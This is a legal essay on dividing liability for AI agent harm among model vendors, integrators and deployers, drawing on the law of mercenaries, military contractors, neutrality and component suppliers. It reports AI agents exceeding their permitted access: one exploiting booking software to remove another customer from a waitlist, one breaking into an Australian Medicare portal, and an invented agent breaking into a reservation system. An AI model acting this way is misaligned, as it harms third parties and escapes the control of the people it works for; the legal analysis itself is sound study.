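# Dividing liability for AI harm among vendors, integrators and deployers: what the law on mercenaries and military contractors offers

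## Hired forces and AI supply chains: the terms and the question

Organisations that use AI systems usually buy them from other companies. A model vendor trains the AI model and supplies access to it, an integrator builds a product on that model, and a deployer uses the product for its own purposes. When the system harms an outsider, each can blame the other two. A similar problem arises when states hire private fighters and guards. A government pays a company, that company pays another, and the person who fires the shot may never have met anyone from the government. Courts and treaty drafters have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and their answers offer precedents for deciding who should pay when a contracted AI system causes harm.

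### Mercenaries and military contractors

In everyday speech, a mercenary is an outsider who joins a war for money. Cyrus the Younger, for example, hired some ten thousand Greeks in 401 BC to take the Persian throne from his brother. The legal meaning is much narrower. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets six conditions, and a fighter must meet all six to count as a mercenary under the treaty.

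A military contractor is a company, or a member of its staff, that provides armed, intelligence or support services to a state or another client for pay. Most contractors are not mercenaries under the law. The modern industry dates to 1965, when British special forces veterans founded WatchGuard International. Some later companies took part in combat, including the South African firm Executive Outcomes, which fought for the government of Angola and then against a guerrilla movement in Sierra Leone in the mid-1990s. Much of the industry does other work, such as guarding buildings, servicing aircraft, training recruits and moving supplies. In December 2008 contractors made up 69 percent of the Pentagon's personnel in Afghanistan, apparently the highest share on record for any American conflict.

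The contracts form a chain. A state signs with a prime contractor, which passes parts of the job to subcontractors, which recruit the individuals who drive, guard or shoot. American supply convoys in Afghanistan depended on a long chain of this kind. Eight trucking companies shared a $2.2 billion Defense Department contract to carry goods, many of them to more than 100 outlying bases, and private security companies protected the trucks. In December 2009 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives was investigating allegations that those security companies were paying warlords and the Taliban for safe passage. If the allegations were right, the United States was helping to fund its own enemy without anyone in Washington having decided to do so.

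Each party in the chain controls something different. The state chooses the mission and can write limits on the use of force into the prime contract. The prime contractor picks and supervises its subcontractors. The company that recruits the guards decides whom to vet, how to train them and whom to dismiss. Supervision can weaken further down the chain. Brigadier General Karl Horst, whose division was responsible for security in Baghdad, complained of the contractors there in 2005 that "there's no authority over them." Some clients also use contractors to outsource liability. This has been one reason aid organisations in dangerous regions have hired security companies, though the main reason is that they lack the skill and time to protect themselves.

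### The AI supply chain

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a database connection, with little human involvement after the initial instruction. In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator, convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to discuss who is responsible for the harm such agents cause. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the IMDA discussion paper that followed, lists model developers, providers of tools and platforms, the firms that assemble agents, the organisations and individuals that use them, and the third parties they affect. A working list in the annex has nine kinds of actor, according to *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026), a summary of the paper by the consultancy Access Partnership.

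Three of these roles do most to shape an agent's behaviour. They line up with the links of a military contract roughly as follows.

| Place in the chain | Hired force | AI supply chain | What the AI party contributes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | State | Deployer | The task, the login credentials, the staff who watch the agent | What the agent can reach, which steps need human approval, when to stop it |
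| Main supplier | Prime contractor | Integrator | The finished product, with its instructions, tools and permission checks | Which actions the product allows and which it blocks |
| Supplier's supplier | Subcontractor | Model vendor | The trained model | Training, safety tests, warnings to customers |
| The one that acts | Individual guard or fighter | AI agent | The act itself | Its next step, though it can owe no legal duty |

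The IMDA paper observes that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's capabilities and safety properties but have limited insight into how it will be used. Companies further down the chain know the use but have less opportunity to alter the model's basic behaviour. A recruiter of guards is in much the same position as the vendor, because it knows the men it has vetted, while the client knows the street they will patrol. The roles also overlap. A business may build its agent on an open model, which anyone can download and modify, and run it on a cloud company's machines. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* treats this arrangement as even harder to sort out.

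The comparison is weak at two points. Victims can sue a guard and prosecutors can charge him, and the prospect of either may restrain him. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued or charged, so the loss must fall on one of the companies or stay with the victim. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan points out in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the statute does not settle how to allocate liability when several companies' systems interact.

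The comparison's other weakness concerns vendors. A subcontractor recruits guards for a known job in a known place, but a vendor may sell access to the same model to thousands of customers and never learn what most of them do with it. This makes it harder to describe the vendor as taking part in any one customer's operation.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Two Australian incidents made these questions practical. In August 2026 a man the press called Andrew told ABC News that he had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI model to websites, calendars, email and payment services. It bypassed the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent exploited inadequate authorisation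 checks in the booking software to remove the customer at the head of the queue. It told Andrew that he had moved from fourth place to third. He asked it to put the other customer back, but it could not.

The people who commented to the magazine blamed different parties. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said that any program of the type could have done the same, and that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such behaviour. His comments shift attention from the product to the model, which was reportedly Anthropic's Claude, although he noted that the precise version was not known. Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at the Australian Catholic University, faulted OpenClaw for giving a model tools without strong guardrails, but saw a greater risk in fragile systems like the gym's. Andrew had asked for a better place in the queue, not for anyone's removal.

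The story rests on Andrew's account, which many readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, relayed the ABC's report without presenting its own findings. ASD (2026) classed the behaviour as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It advised users to have a human approve an agent's actions, and online services to look for weaknesses that agents might find.

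The evidence for the Medicare breach is much firmer, because OpenAI has admitted it. On 19 June 2026 one of its agents, researching medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September.

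In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access, which took place during internal training and evaluation, and for its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review. He also sought advice on whether any offence had occurred, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

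The two incidents pose different problems for allocating liability. OpenAI trained the model, ran the agent and set its task, so it was vendor, integrator and deployer at once and had no supplier or customer to blame. The nearest military parallel is harm done by a state's own soldiers. The gym booking, though trivial, corresponds to harm done by a military contractor, because one party made the model, another made the product, and a third gave the instruction.

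Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported in September that OpenAI was being sued over attacks by its agents and that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the law, especially for model developers. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. If both are right, the law is least clear about the developers, who are often best placed to bear primary responsibility.

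### Status, attribution and the contractor's own liability

Arguments about hired forces tend to confuse three separate questions. One is whether the hired person is legally a soldier, a civilian or a mercenary. The answer comes mainly from the international law of armed conflict. It does not determine whom a bereaved family can sue, and its consequences fall largely on the fighter. For example, a mercenary has no right to be a combatant or a prisoner of war.

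Another question is attribution, which means legally treating one party's conduct as another's. A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules for deciding whose acts count as the state's. These rules are part of the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state has broken its international obligations and what it then owes. International courts have developed several tests for attributing a private group's conduct to a state, based on how much control the state had over the group.

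The remaining question is whether the hired party is liable for its own conduct. This is mainly a matter of domestic tort law, the civil law on compensation for wrongs other than breaches of contract. The most common tort is negligence, for which a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that was not too remote. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

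A dispute over the American company Blackwater shows how easily the questions are confused. In October 2007, after a two-year study, the United Nations described the use of contractors like Blackwater as "a new form of mercenary activity". A spokesman for the US mission to the UN had rejected the word as inaccurate and demeaning. They disagreed about the contractors' status. Even if the UN was right, the United States would not automatically be responsible for a particular shooting, because that depends on the relation between the government and the guards, and no court would yet have ordered the company to pay anyone. If the contractors were lawful, as the spokesman's position implied, their acts could still count as the state's, and the company could still owe damages. A state can also be responsible for an act while the company that carried it out is liable for the same act in a domestic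 court.

The international law of state responsibility binds states, not companies. No treaty makes a business answer for its software supplier in the way that a state may have to answer for a militia, and a victim cannot use these rules to bring a claim against an integrator. An international test of control can be cited as an argument in a dispute over an AI supply chain, but a domestic court needs its own reasons to adopt it. Domestic law has similar rules, such as an employer's liability for the wrongs of employees, but they fit AI agents awkwardly. Access Partnership notes that the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, is of limited use in Singapore because an AI agent is not a legal person. Tort judgments against military contractors are easier to apply to AI, since software firms already answer to the same kind of court under the same kind of law.

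### An invented case

The following case is invented, and its facts stay fixed throughout. A travel company, the deployer, uses an AI agent to make bookings. A software firm, the integrator, built the agent on a vendor's model. One day the agent meets a closed booking page. It does not stop and report the failure. It breaks into another company's reservation system and causes that company a loss of $10 million. Nobody at the three companies told it to do this, but each of them had a part in what happened:

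- The vendor had seen such behaviour in its own tests and had disclosed it only in part.
- The integrator had removed a permission check from the product.
- The deployer had granted the agent administrator credentials and had ignored two alerts.

The IMDA group worked with a similar hypothetical months before the gym booking made the news. In Access Partnership's summary, an AI personal assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, finds its usual route blocked and breaks into a cloud provider's servers.

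Each company could defend itself by pointing, truthfully, to somebody else's failure. The travel company bought a finished product and never touched the model. The software firm did not hand out the administrator credentials or train a model to break into things. The vendor had never heard of the travel company and had given some warning. The three questions are also distinct on these facts. On status, the companies are separate businesses that deal with one another by contract. On attribution, a court would ask whether the break-in counts as the travel company's own act. On own conduct, it would ask, for instance, whether the vendor's partial disclosure fell below the care it owed.

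The Singapore lawyers were troubled by the agent that does something unforeseeable although every company in the chain has taken the relevant safeguards, and they left open who should then bear the loss. The case here is designed to avoid that difficulty. Every company could have taken more care, and the vendor had seen the danger in its own tests.

The reservation company has no contract with any of the three. They may have agreed among themselves who bears which risk, but ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the reservation company's claim lies mainly in tort. To prove that claim, it will need the vendor's test results, the integrator's record of the missing check and the deployer's alert logs. The companies it wants to sue hold all of that evidence, and the IMDA paper warns that cost, time and trade secrecy may keep a claimant from establishing the full facts.

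## Decide whether each supplier sold a product or provided a service

The reservation company could use the vendor's test results and the other two companies' records in two kinds of claim. A claim that a supplier sold an unsafe product depends on the product's design, its warnings and its condition when it left the seller. A claim that a supplier performed a service badly depends on how the supplier acted while doing the work.

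This choice has to come early because it determines which later questions are relevant. Attribution tests are used to determine whether a hired party acts on behalf of the party that hired it, so they don't apply to a rifle manufacturer. A supplier that only sold a product is responsible for the product, while one that provided a service may also have been acting for its customer. A report on AI liability by Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po, similarly has policymakers choose a liability regime before they divide liability among the companies or deal with evidence that only the companies hold, according to Mozilla (2025), which commissioned it.

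### Arms dealers, recruiters and telegraph companies

Hague Convention V, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), treats these two kinds of supplier differently in its rules for neutral states during a war on land. Article 4 bars anyone from forming a corps of combatants or opening a recruiting agency on neutral territory to help one side, and Article 5 obliges the neutral state to prevent it. Under Article 6, the state is not responsible for people who cross the frontier separately to offer their services. Article 7 does not require it to stop exports of arms, munitions or anything else of use to an army or fleet. A neutral government could therefore let a factory export rifles to a country at war, but it had to close an office that was recruiting soldiers for that country.

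The convention treats individuals in much the same way. A citizen of a neutral country loses the protection of neutrality by enlisting with one side, but not by selling it supplies or lending it money, provided that neither the person nor the supplies come from the other side's territory or territory it occupies.

The drafters tolerated ordinary trade, including trade in weapons, but objected to an organised force or a facility dedicated to one side. This distinction does not exactly match the one between goods and services. Article 8 does not require a neutral state to stop an army from using private companies' telegraph cables, even though a telegraph company provides a service. Article 3, however, forbids an army to use a wireless station that it set up on neutral soil before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages.

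On this reading, a vendor that sells thousands of customers access to the same model resembles the arms exporter or the telegraph company. A firm that assembles agents, equips them with tools and sends them out to do a customer's work is closer to someone raising a corps. Article 6 has no good counterpart in AI. It presumably relieves the state of responsibility because each volunteer has chosen to go, but a model does not choose its customers. A vendor therefore could not use that reasoning to deny responsibility for an agent that strayed from its task.

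The convention deals only with what a neutral government must prevent, and it neither creates nor excludes an arms dealer's liability to a victim. But someone allocating liability for AI can use it to sort suppliers.

### The *Alabama*

An arbitration 35 years earlier had already shown where ordinary trade ends. During the American Civil War, a private yard in the port of Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, the southern states that had broken away from the Union. Two other ships sailed from Britain and armed it near Terceira in the Azores. It attacked American shipping under a Confederate captain. The British government had not built the ship, armed it or ordered any of the attacks.

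The United States still claimed against Britain, and in 1871 the two governments agreed to put the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. The award appears in full in Moore's *Alabama Claims Arbitration 1872*. All five found that Britain had failed in its duty over the *Alabama*. American diplomats had warned the British government while the ship was being built, but it ordered the ship's detention too late for anyone to carry out the order. British colonies later let the *Alabama* into their ports several times. The tribunal held that a neutral government must use due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war.

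The tribunal also rejected two excuses that a company in an AI supply chain might try. Britain remained responsible for its earlier breach even though another party, the Confederacy, commissioned the ship as a warship after it left Britain. Britain also could not defend itself by arguing that its own laws gave it too little power to act.

The tribunal voted four to one to order Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. The sum settled all the American claims, including those over two other Confederate cruisers, the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*. It did not include the cost of hunting the cruisers or the earnings that American shipowners had hoped to make. The tribunal also rejected the claims for indirect damages, as the Library of Congress notes in *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023).

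The *Shenandoah* is a better comparison for a general-purpose AI model. It left London as a merchant ship, the *Sea King*, and became a Confederate cruiser only near Madeira, far from British shores. The arbitrators unanimously found that Britain was not at fault for anything up to and including this conversion. The ship later called at the British port of Melbourne, where it secretly enlisted men. By three votes to two, the tribunal found that the authorities there had been negligent in letting it recruit, and held Britain liable for everything the ship did after it left.

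Two features of the case limit its value as a precedent. According to Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration*, Britain effectively conceded liability before the arbitration began by accepting that rules of due diligence applied. Britain also paid as a government that had failed to stop a supplier, not as the supplier itself, so the closest AI equivalent would be a regulator that ignored warnings about a vendor. The contrast between the two ships still helps classify the vendor. The Liverpool yard built the *290* for a customer known to be at war, while the *Sea King* was a merchant ship that someone else later adapted.

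### Suppliers that stay after the sale

The law of 1907 rests on the assumption that an arms maker's role ends at delivery, but military AI companies often keep working on what they have sold. In *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (July 2026), Mouratidi compared these companies with military contractors and makers of conventional weapons, and found that they fit neither group well.

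AI companies resemble contractors in that no treaty binds them directly. A voluntary code for private security companies arguably covers their work, since it extends to operational support and surveillance, but it was written with the physical presence of armed staff in mind. AI companies mostly make decisions about data, software design and interfaces, which shape what an army sees of the battlefield. They resemble weapon makers in that their employees seldom take a direct part in fighting and states must check whether the finished system is lawful before using it. Arms makers also face export controls, but these are harder to apply to AI, which consists of algorithms, data and models from many companies in several countries.

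Mouratidi argues for treating AI supply as a service because the supplier's work continues after delivery. The models in current military use are "frozen", meaning they do not learn during use, so people have to monitor them, collect feedback and retrain them as a conflict changes. Some states would prefer to take over this maintenance after the sale but admit that they lack the expertise. The supplier's engineers therefore routinely work inside the military, and armies have begun to buy basic versions that the supplier continues to develop. Mouratidi calls this arrangement "more akin" to buying a service and sees it as a possible similarity between AI suppliers and military contractors.

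Weapon makers had begun to provide services as well as sell products before modern AI. Dickinson explains in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that the manufacturer of a drone often maintains it too. Contractors have fuelled and armed drones, helped with take-off and landing, and watched the live footage. A single 24-hour patrol by an armed Predator or Reaper takes about 350 people, many of them contractors. The US Air Force has said that contractors do not make targeting decisions, but Dickinson cites a 2013 press report suggesting that one contractor, watching live video, had in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

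Of the two features in Mouratidi's argument, engineers who sit with the customer and help run its operations are stronger evidence of a service than remote updates are. Those engineers are doing the customer's work, much as Dickinson's video analysts were. A vendor that releases a new version of its model to every customer at once has changed its product but has not joined any customer's operation. A travel company that buys a booking agent is also unlikely to have the vendor's engineers in its office.

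### Where the mercenary comparison misleads

An AI agent, unlike a rifle, takes steps nobody specified, so it is tempting to compare it with a fighter. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) examined four comparisons for weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and rejected all of them as a basis for regulation.

Autonomous weapons are most often compared to ordinary weapons or to combatants, and the choice can decide whether an army may use them. The law on weapons requires that a design be lawful and capable of lawful use, while the law on combatants relies on training people and punishing those who break the rules. An army may field an autonomous system classed as a weapon as long as somebody can aim it at lawful targets, but one classed as a combatant must tell soldiers from civilians by itself, which Crootof thought the systems of 2018 could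 not do. She accuses campaigners for and against a ban of switching between the two comparisons as it suits them. Child soldiers and animals are closer comparisons in some ways, since both can act unpredictably and neither can readily be guilty of a war crime. But the ban on child soldiers exists to protect children, and there is hardly any law on animals in combat to borrow.

Crootof objects that comparing the system to a weapon understates its independence, while the other three comparisons overstate it. The mercenary comparison also overstates it. A hired guard can refuse an order or desert. Some models refuse harmful requests, but they do so because of their training, which a company can change. A court can punish a guard but not an AI system, so rules that work by threatening the individual fighter do not transfer. Companies can also control an AI system in ways that no commander can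 control a guard, by removing an ability altogether or making the system wait for approval before each step.

She also objects that analogies limit what people imagine, because they suggest a single body acting alone when the real system may be a network. In the invented case, the agent consists of the vendor's model, the integrator's software and the deployer's credentials, so no single company supplied "the mercenary".

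Crootof proposes new law written for autonomous weapons. Charlie Dunlap, whom she cites, has long argued instead for strictly applying the existing law of war to every new weapon. Crootof accepts that an analogy can be sound for one question and wrong for another. An autonomous truck may be a vehicle when deciding whether speed limits apply to it, but more like a driver or employee when deciding who pays after a crash. Similarly, the precedents on hired forces can still help compare the companies in a supply chain with one another, though they are little help in deciding what kind of thing an AI agent is.

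### The rule for component suppliers

Domestic tort law already has a rule for a company whose part ends up in somebody else's machine. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, set it out in 1997. The seller of a component is liable for harm that the finished product does to people or property in either of two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
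- The seller takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Justia's page on the California jury instruction *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* quotes the same test of substantial participation from a California Supreme Court decision.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a Sharp microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu had made the presses, and another company, Orii, had drawn up the layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that shut down the line if anything broke it. On the last press, a robot that unloaded finished parts blocked the beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September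 1996 Davis reached between the disabled sensors to clear some scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the Komatsu press on its own. A federal trial court had ruled for Komatsu, and an appeals court then asked the Tennessee judges whether their state recognised the component rule at all. They held that it did. Without it, they reasoned, every parts maker would need experts to second-guess the machines its customers built. They also adopted the Institute's guidance on what counts as substantial participation. Designing a part specifically for the finished product at the manufacturer's invitation can count, and so can helping to alter the product to take the part or playing a substantial role in choosing it. Simply building to the buyer's specifications does not count, nor does technical advice alone. (Military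 contractors that follow government specifications have a separate defence.)

A court has since applied the rule to a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her teenage son, who had used the chatbot Character A.I. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that kept Google in the case as a component manufacturer. These included that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that the complaint identified no proprietary Google part in the product, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. The judge pointed instead to Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI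 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The May 2025 ruling let a defective-design claim about a chatbot go ahead. It did not find Google liable, since it came before trial, when a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the case as a sign that American courts now look at how software functions and do not accept "we provide a service" as a complete answer.

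How well the rule suits AI is debatable, partly because it assumes that the company assembling the product knows enough to judge the parts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) compares AI supply chains with the chains of parts makers in manufacturing, but finds that no single company in an AI supply chain fully understands how the system works. An integrator that cannot inspect a model's inner workings is less able to judge the model than a factory is to judge a press it buys.

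The rule also works only if the component remains distinct within the product. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that this separation is lost with general-purpose AI, because later uses "morph" the product itself. Product liability also normally depends on whether the defect existed when the product left the maker. That test is difficult to apply to AI products because customers may alter them long afterwards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would reduce the developer's liability, and increase the deployer's or user's, when a later company removes the developer's safeguards.

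In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Botero Arcila defends the approach but loosens the test, turning principles from the law on component and raw-material suppliers into factors for a court to weigh. These include each company's expertise, the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use. Weighing factors works better for a changing product than the two-part rule does, but it makes the result harder to predict.

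Under the EU's AI Act, a company's role can change with what it does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, and the original provider must cooperate. A booking agent is unlikely to be high-risk, so this provision would probably not apply to the invented case.

### The vendor and the integrator in the invented case

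*Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (European Law Institute, 2026) offers the most practical test of whether software is a product or a service. The institute tentatively proposes asking who uses the software under their own authority. It compares buying a car (a product) with taking a taxi (a service). The buyer decides to use that car, starts it, steers it and checks that it has arrived, while a taxi passenger leaves all of this to the company. For software, the test asks who chose it for the task, who decides when it runs, who gives it its inputs and who checks its output. Running the software on the supplier's servers does not by itself make it a service.

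The travel company chose an agent to make its bookings, gave it administrator credentials and received the alerts. It used the agent under its own authority, so the integrator, a software firm, sold it a product. The integrator would have provided a service if it had run the agent itself and only taken booking requests from the travel company.

Each company needs to be classified separately, because one supply chain can include both products and services. In one of the institute's examples, a hospital uses an AI system that misses a patient's cancer. The system is treated as a product in deciding the developer's liability, while the hospital's reading of the output is treated as a service in deciding its own. Similarly, the travel company uses someone else's product to provide a service to its customers.

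The vendor's position depends on facts that the invented case leaves open. If the vendor only licenses its standard model, it is a component seller, and the reservation company must show that the model itself was defective. The company's best evidence is that the vendor saw such break-ins in its own tests, which suggests that the model would be dangerous in any product with similar tools. The vendor would reply that a model cannot break into anything without tools and credentials, and that a sound part does not become defective because a customer builds something dangerous around it. An earlier case that the Tennessee court discussed supports this reply. A worker fell into an open pit around a furnace, and the furnace maker was not liable because the employer had designed the pit.

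Now suppose that the vendor also tunes the model by training it further on the integrator's booking tasks. Tuning alone would not bring the vendor under the rule, which does not cover building to a buyer's specifications. But if the vendor's engineers also help decide which tools the agent gets and what it does at a closed booking page, they are taking a substantial part in the design. The reservation company could then succeed against the vendor by showing that the combination was defective, without proving that the model itself was. If the integrator later removed the permission check on its own, the vendor could still argue that the defect did not come from the part of the design it shared in.

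| What the vendor does | Classification | When it is liable under product or service rules |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses its standard model | Seller of a component | The model itself is defective and the defect causes the harm |
| Tunes the model to the integrator's specifications | Seller of a component | The same |
| Tunes the model and helps to design the agent | Seller of a component that shares in the design | Also if the integration makes the agent defective and that defect causes the harm |
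| Runs the agent for the customer | Provider of a service | It carries out the work carelessly and causes the harm |

The *Alabama* award points to a stricter result in the second row. The tribunal held Britain responsible even though a customer had ordered the *290*, because the ship's purpose was plain and the warnings were specific. By that reasoning, a vendor that tunes a model for a use it knows to be dangerous should not escape liability because it followed the customer's specifications. A domestic court could reach a similar result by asking Botero Arcila's question about foreseeable uses.

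The kind of loss may matter more than any of these classifications. The American component rule covers harm to people and property, and the European Law Institute notes that the EU directive does not compensate purely financial loss. The reservation company may have a product claim in the United States if the break-in damaged its systems, but if the $10 million is only lost business, it will probably have to prove negligence, even against suppliers that sold products.

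## Ask whether the hired party formally belongs to the hirer

The travel company in the invented case used its booking agent under its own authority, much as a state uses its soldiers. If a soldier breaks the laws of war, the state is responsible even if it had forbidden the act, because the soldier is part of its armed forces. The first thing to check when deciding whether an act counts as the hirer's own is therefore whether the hired party formally belongs to the hirer. If it does, nobody has to establish who gave which order or how closely anyone was supervising.

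### Who belongs to an army

The treaties define membership mainly to settle who may fight and how an enemy must treat the people it captures. The regulations attached to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), on war on land, give militias and volunteer corps the same rights and duties as an army if they meet four conditions:

- They have a commander who is responsible for his subordinates.
- They have a fixed emblem that others can recognise at a distance.
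- They carry their arms openly.
- They follow the laws and customs of war.

Article 4A(2) of the Third Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on prisoners of war, keeps these conditions for militias outside the regular army and adds that the militia must belong to a party to the conflict. The state need not have announced this relationship. *From Wagner to Africa Corps* (Gurin, 2025) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these treaties, accepts that a contract, logistical support or joint operations may show that a group fights on a state's behalf.

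Additional Protocol I replaced the list with a shorter definition in 1977. Under Article 43, a party's armed forces are all organised armed groups whose command is responsible to that party for the conduct of its subordinates. They must also have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Opinio Juris' *Status of Private Military Companies Personnel under IHL* (2023) draws two criteria from this definition for deciding whether a private company is part of a state's forces. Most armed guard companies are organised well enough, but their chain of command is a problem because guards usually answer to managers whose only tie to the state is a contract.

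Some contractors are entitled to be treated as prisoners of war without belonging to the army. The Hague Regulations cover contractors, newspaper reporters and sutlers (traders who sold provisions to soldiers) who follow an army "without directly belonging to it". If the enemy captures and detains them, it must treat them as prisoners of war, provided they carry a certificate from the army they were accompanying. Article 4A(4) of the Third Geneva Convention has a similar rule for supply contractors and other authorised civilians. A captured supply driver can therefore have a soldier's protection even though the state isn't responsible for his conduct as it would be for a soldier's.

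### The six conditions for a mercenary

Private guards who don't belong to an army are normally civilians, and a state that captures them can prosecute them just for fighting. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Accountability for Crimes of Personnel of the Wagner Group in Ukraine* (2023) treats mercenaries as a special category of civilian with an "extremely narrow" definition. The table applies the six conditions of Article 47 to an American who guarded diplomats in Iraq for Blackwater and a Russian who fought in Mali for the Wagner Group, a Russian military company.

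| Condition | US guard employed by Blackwater in Iraq | Russian Wagner fighter in Mali |
|---|---|---|
| Joined through special recruitment to fight in an armed conflict | Doubtful, since the job was guarding | Probably met, though Russia calls its personnel instructors |
| Takes a direct part in the hostilities | Depends on the task | Met if he fought |
| Fights essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank get | Possibly met | Hard to prove, since the contract is secret |
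| Is an outsider, without the nationality of any party and not living on territory that one of them controls | Not met, because the United States was a party | Met, unless Russia is itself a party |
| Is not a member of a party's armed forces | Met | Disputed |
| Is not on official duty as a member of the armed forces of a state outside the conflict | Met | Disputed |

The American guard is not a mercenary, because a mercenary must meet every condition in the definition and he fails the one on nationality. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and private military/security companies* explains that no national of a party to the conflict can be a mercenary. A guard from a neutral country who stood at the same gate for the same pay would meet that condition, but he would also have to meet the others, including direct participation in the fighting. The ICRC's examples of direct participation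 include guarding a military base against enemy attack, but protecting a diplomat from robbers would not normally count.

Article 47 would make no difference to the Wagner fighter in Mali, even if he met all six of its conditions. The ICRC points out that the only consequence of being a mercenary under humanitarian law is the loss of combatant and prisoner-of-war status in an international armed conflict. Mali's government has been fighting armed groups inside its own country, and a fighter in an internal war has no such status to lose.

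A Wagner fighter in Mali might not meet the other conditions for being a mercenary. In March 2022, Malian troops and Wagner fighters carried out a five-day operation in the town of Moura. UN human rights investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that more than 500 people were killed, most of them by summary execution, according to *A new court case might hold Mali responsible for the mercenaries* (Johari, 2026). A man who fought there would easily meet the second condition, taking a direct part in hostilities. But Mali has not disclosed its contract with Wagner, which makes it hard to compare his pay with a Malian soldier's. His motives may also have been mixed. *Beyond the 'mercenary' label* (Bamigboye and Kinsey, 2026) notes that a court would have to separate private gain from ideology, group loyalty and a desire for adventure.

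The last two conditions depend on Wagner's disputed relationship with Russia and Mali. Gurin thinks the group "clearly fits" the description of armed forces in Article 43. If he is right, its members are not mercenaries, at least when they fight for a state whose forces they belong to. The argument that they are Russian forces on official duty has become stronger since the Africa Corps, which is under the Russian defence ministry, took over Wagner's operations in Africa.

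A state can also change someone's status with paperwork. In 1997 Papua New Guinea hired the military company Sandline under a contract that required its personnel to enrol as "Special Constables" and carry identity cards. Bamigboye and Kinsey cite this as a way of making the mercenary label harder to apply. But a government that has sworn in foreign fighters as constables will find it harder to deny responsibility for them.

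### Two treaties that make it a crime

Article 47 took away a mercenary's privileges but did not make being a mercenary a crime. Hired foreigners had fought in several African wars over the previous decade and a half, and a month after Article 47 was adopted in 1977, the Organisation of African Unity adopted a convention that made being a mercenary a crime. The convention also covers people who organise, finance, train or assist mercenaries.

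The UN convention of 1989 is open to states everywhere and similarly makes it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries. Its main definition repeats five of the six conditions in Article 47 almost word for word, and the sixth, direct participation, becomes part of the offence that the mercenary himself commits. A second definition covers outsiders recruited for a violent plot to overthrow a government or break up a state's territory, even in peacetime. The convention took twelve years to come into force, and only 32 states had joined by January 2010, according to the ICRC. More than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I.

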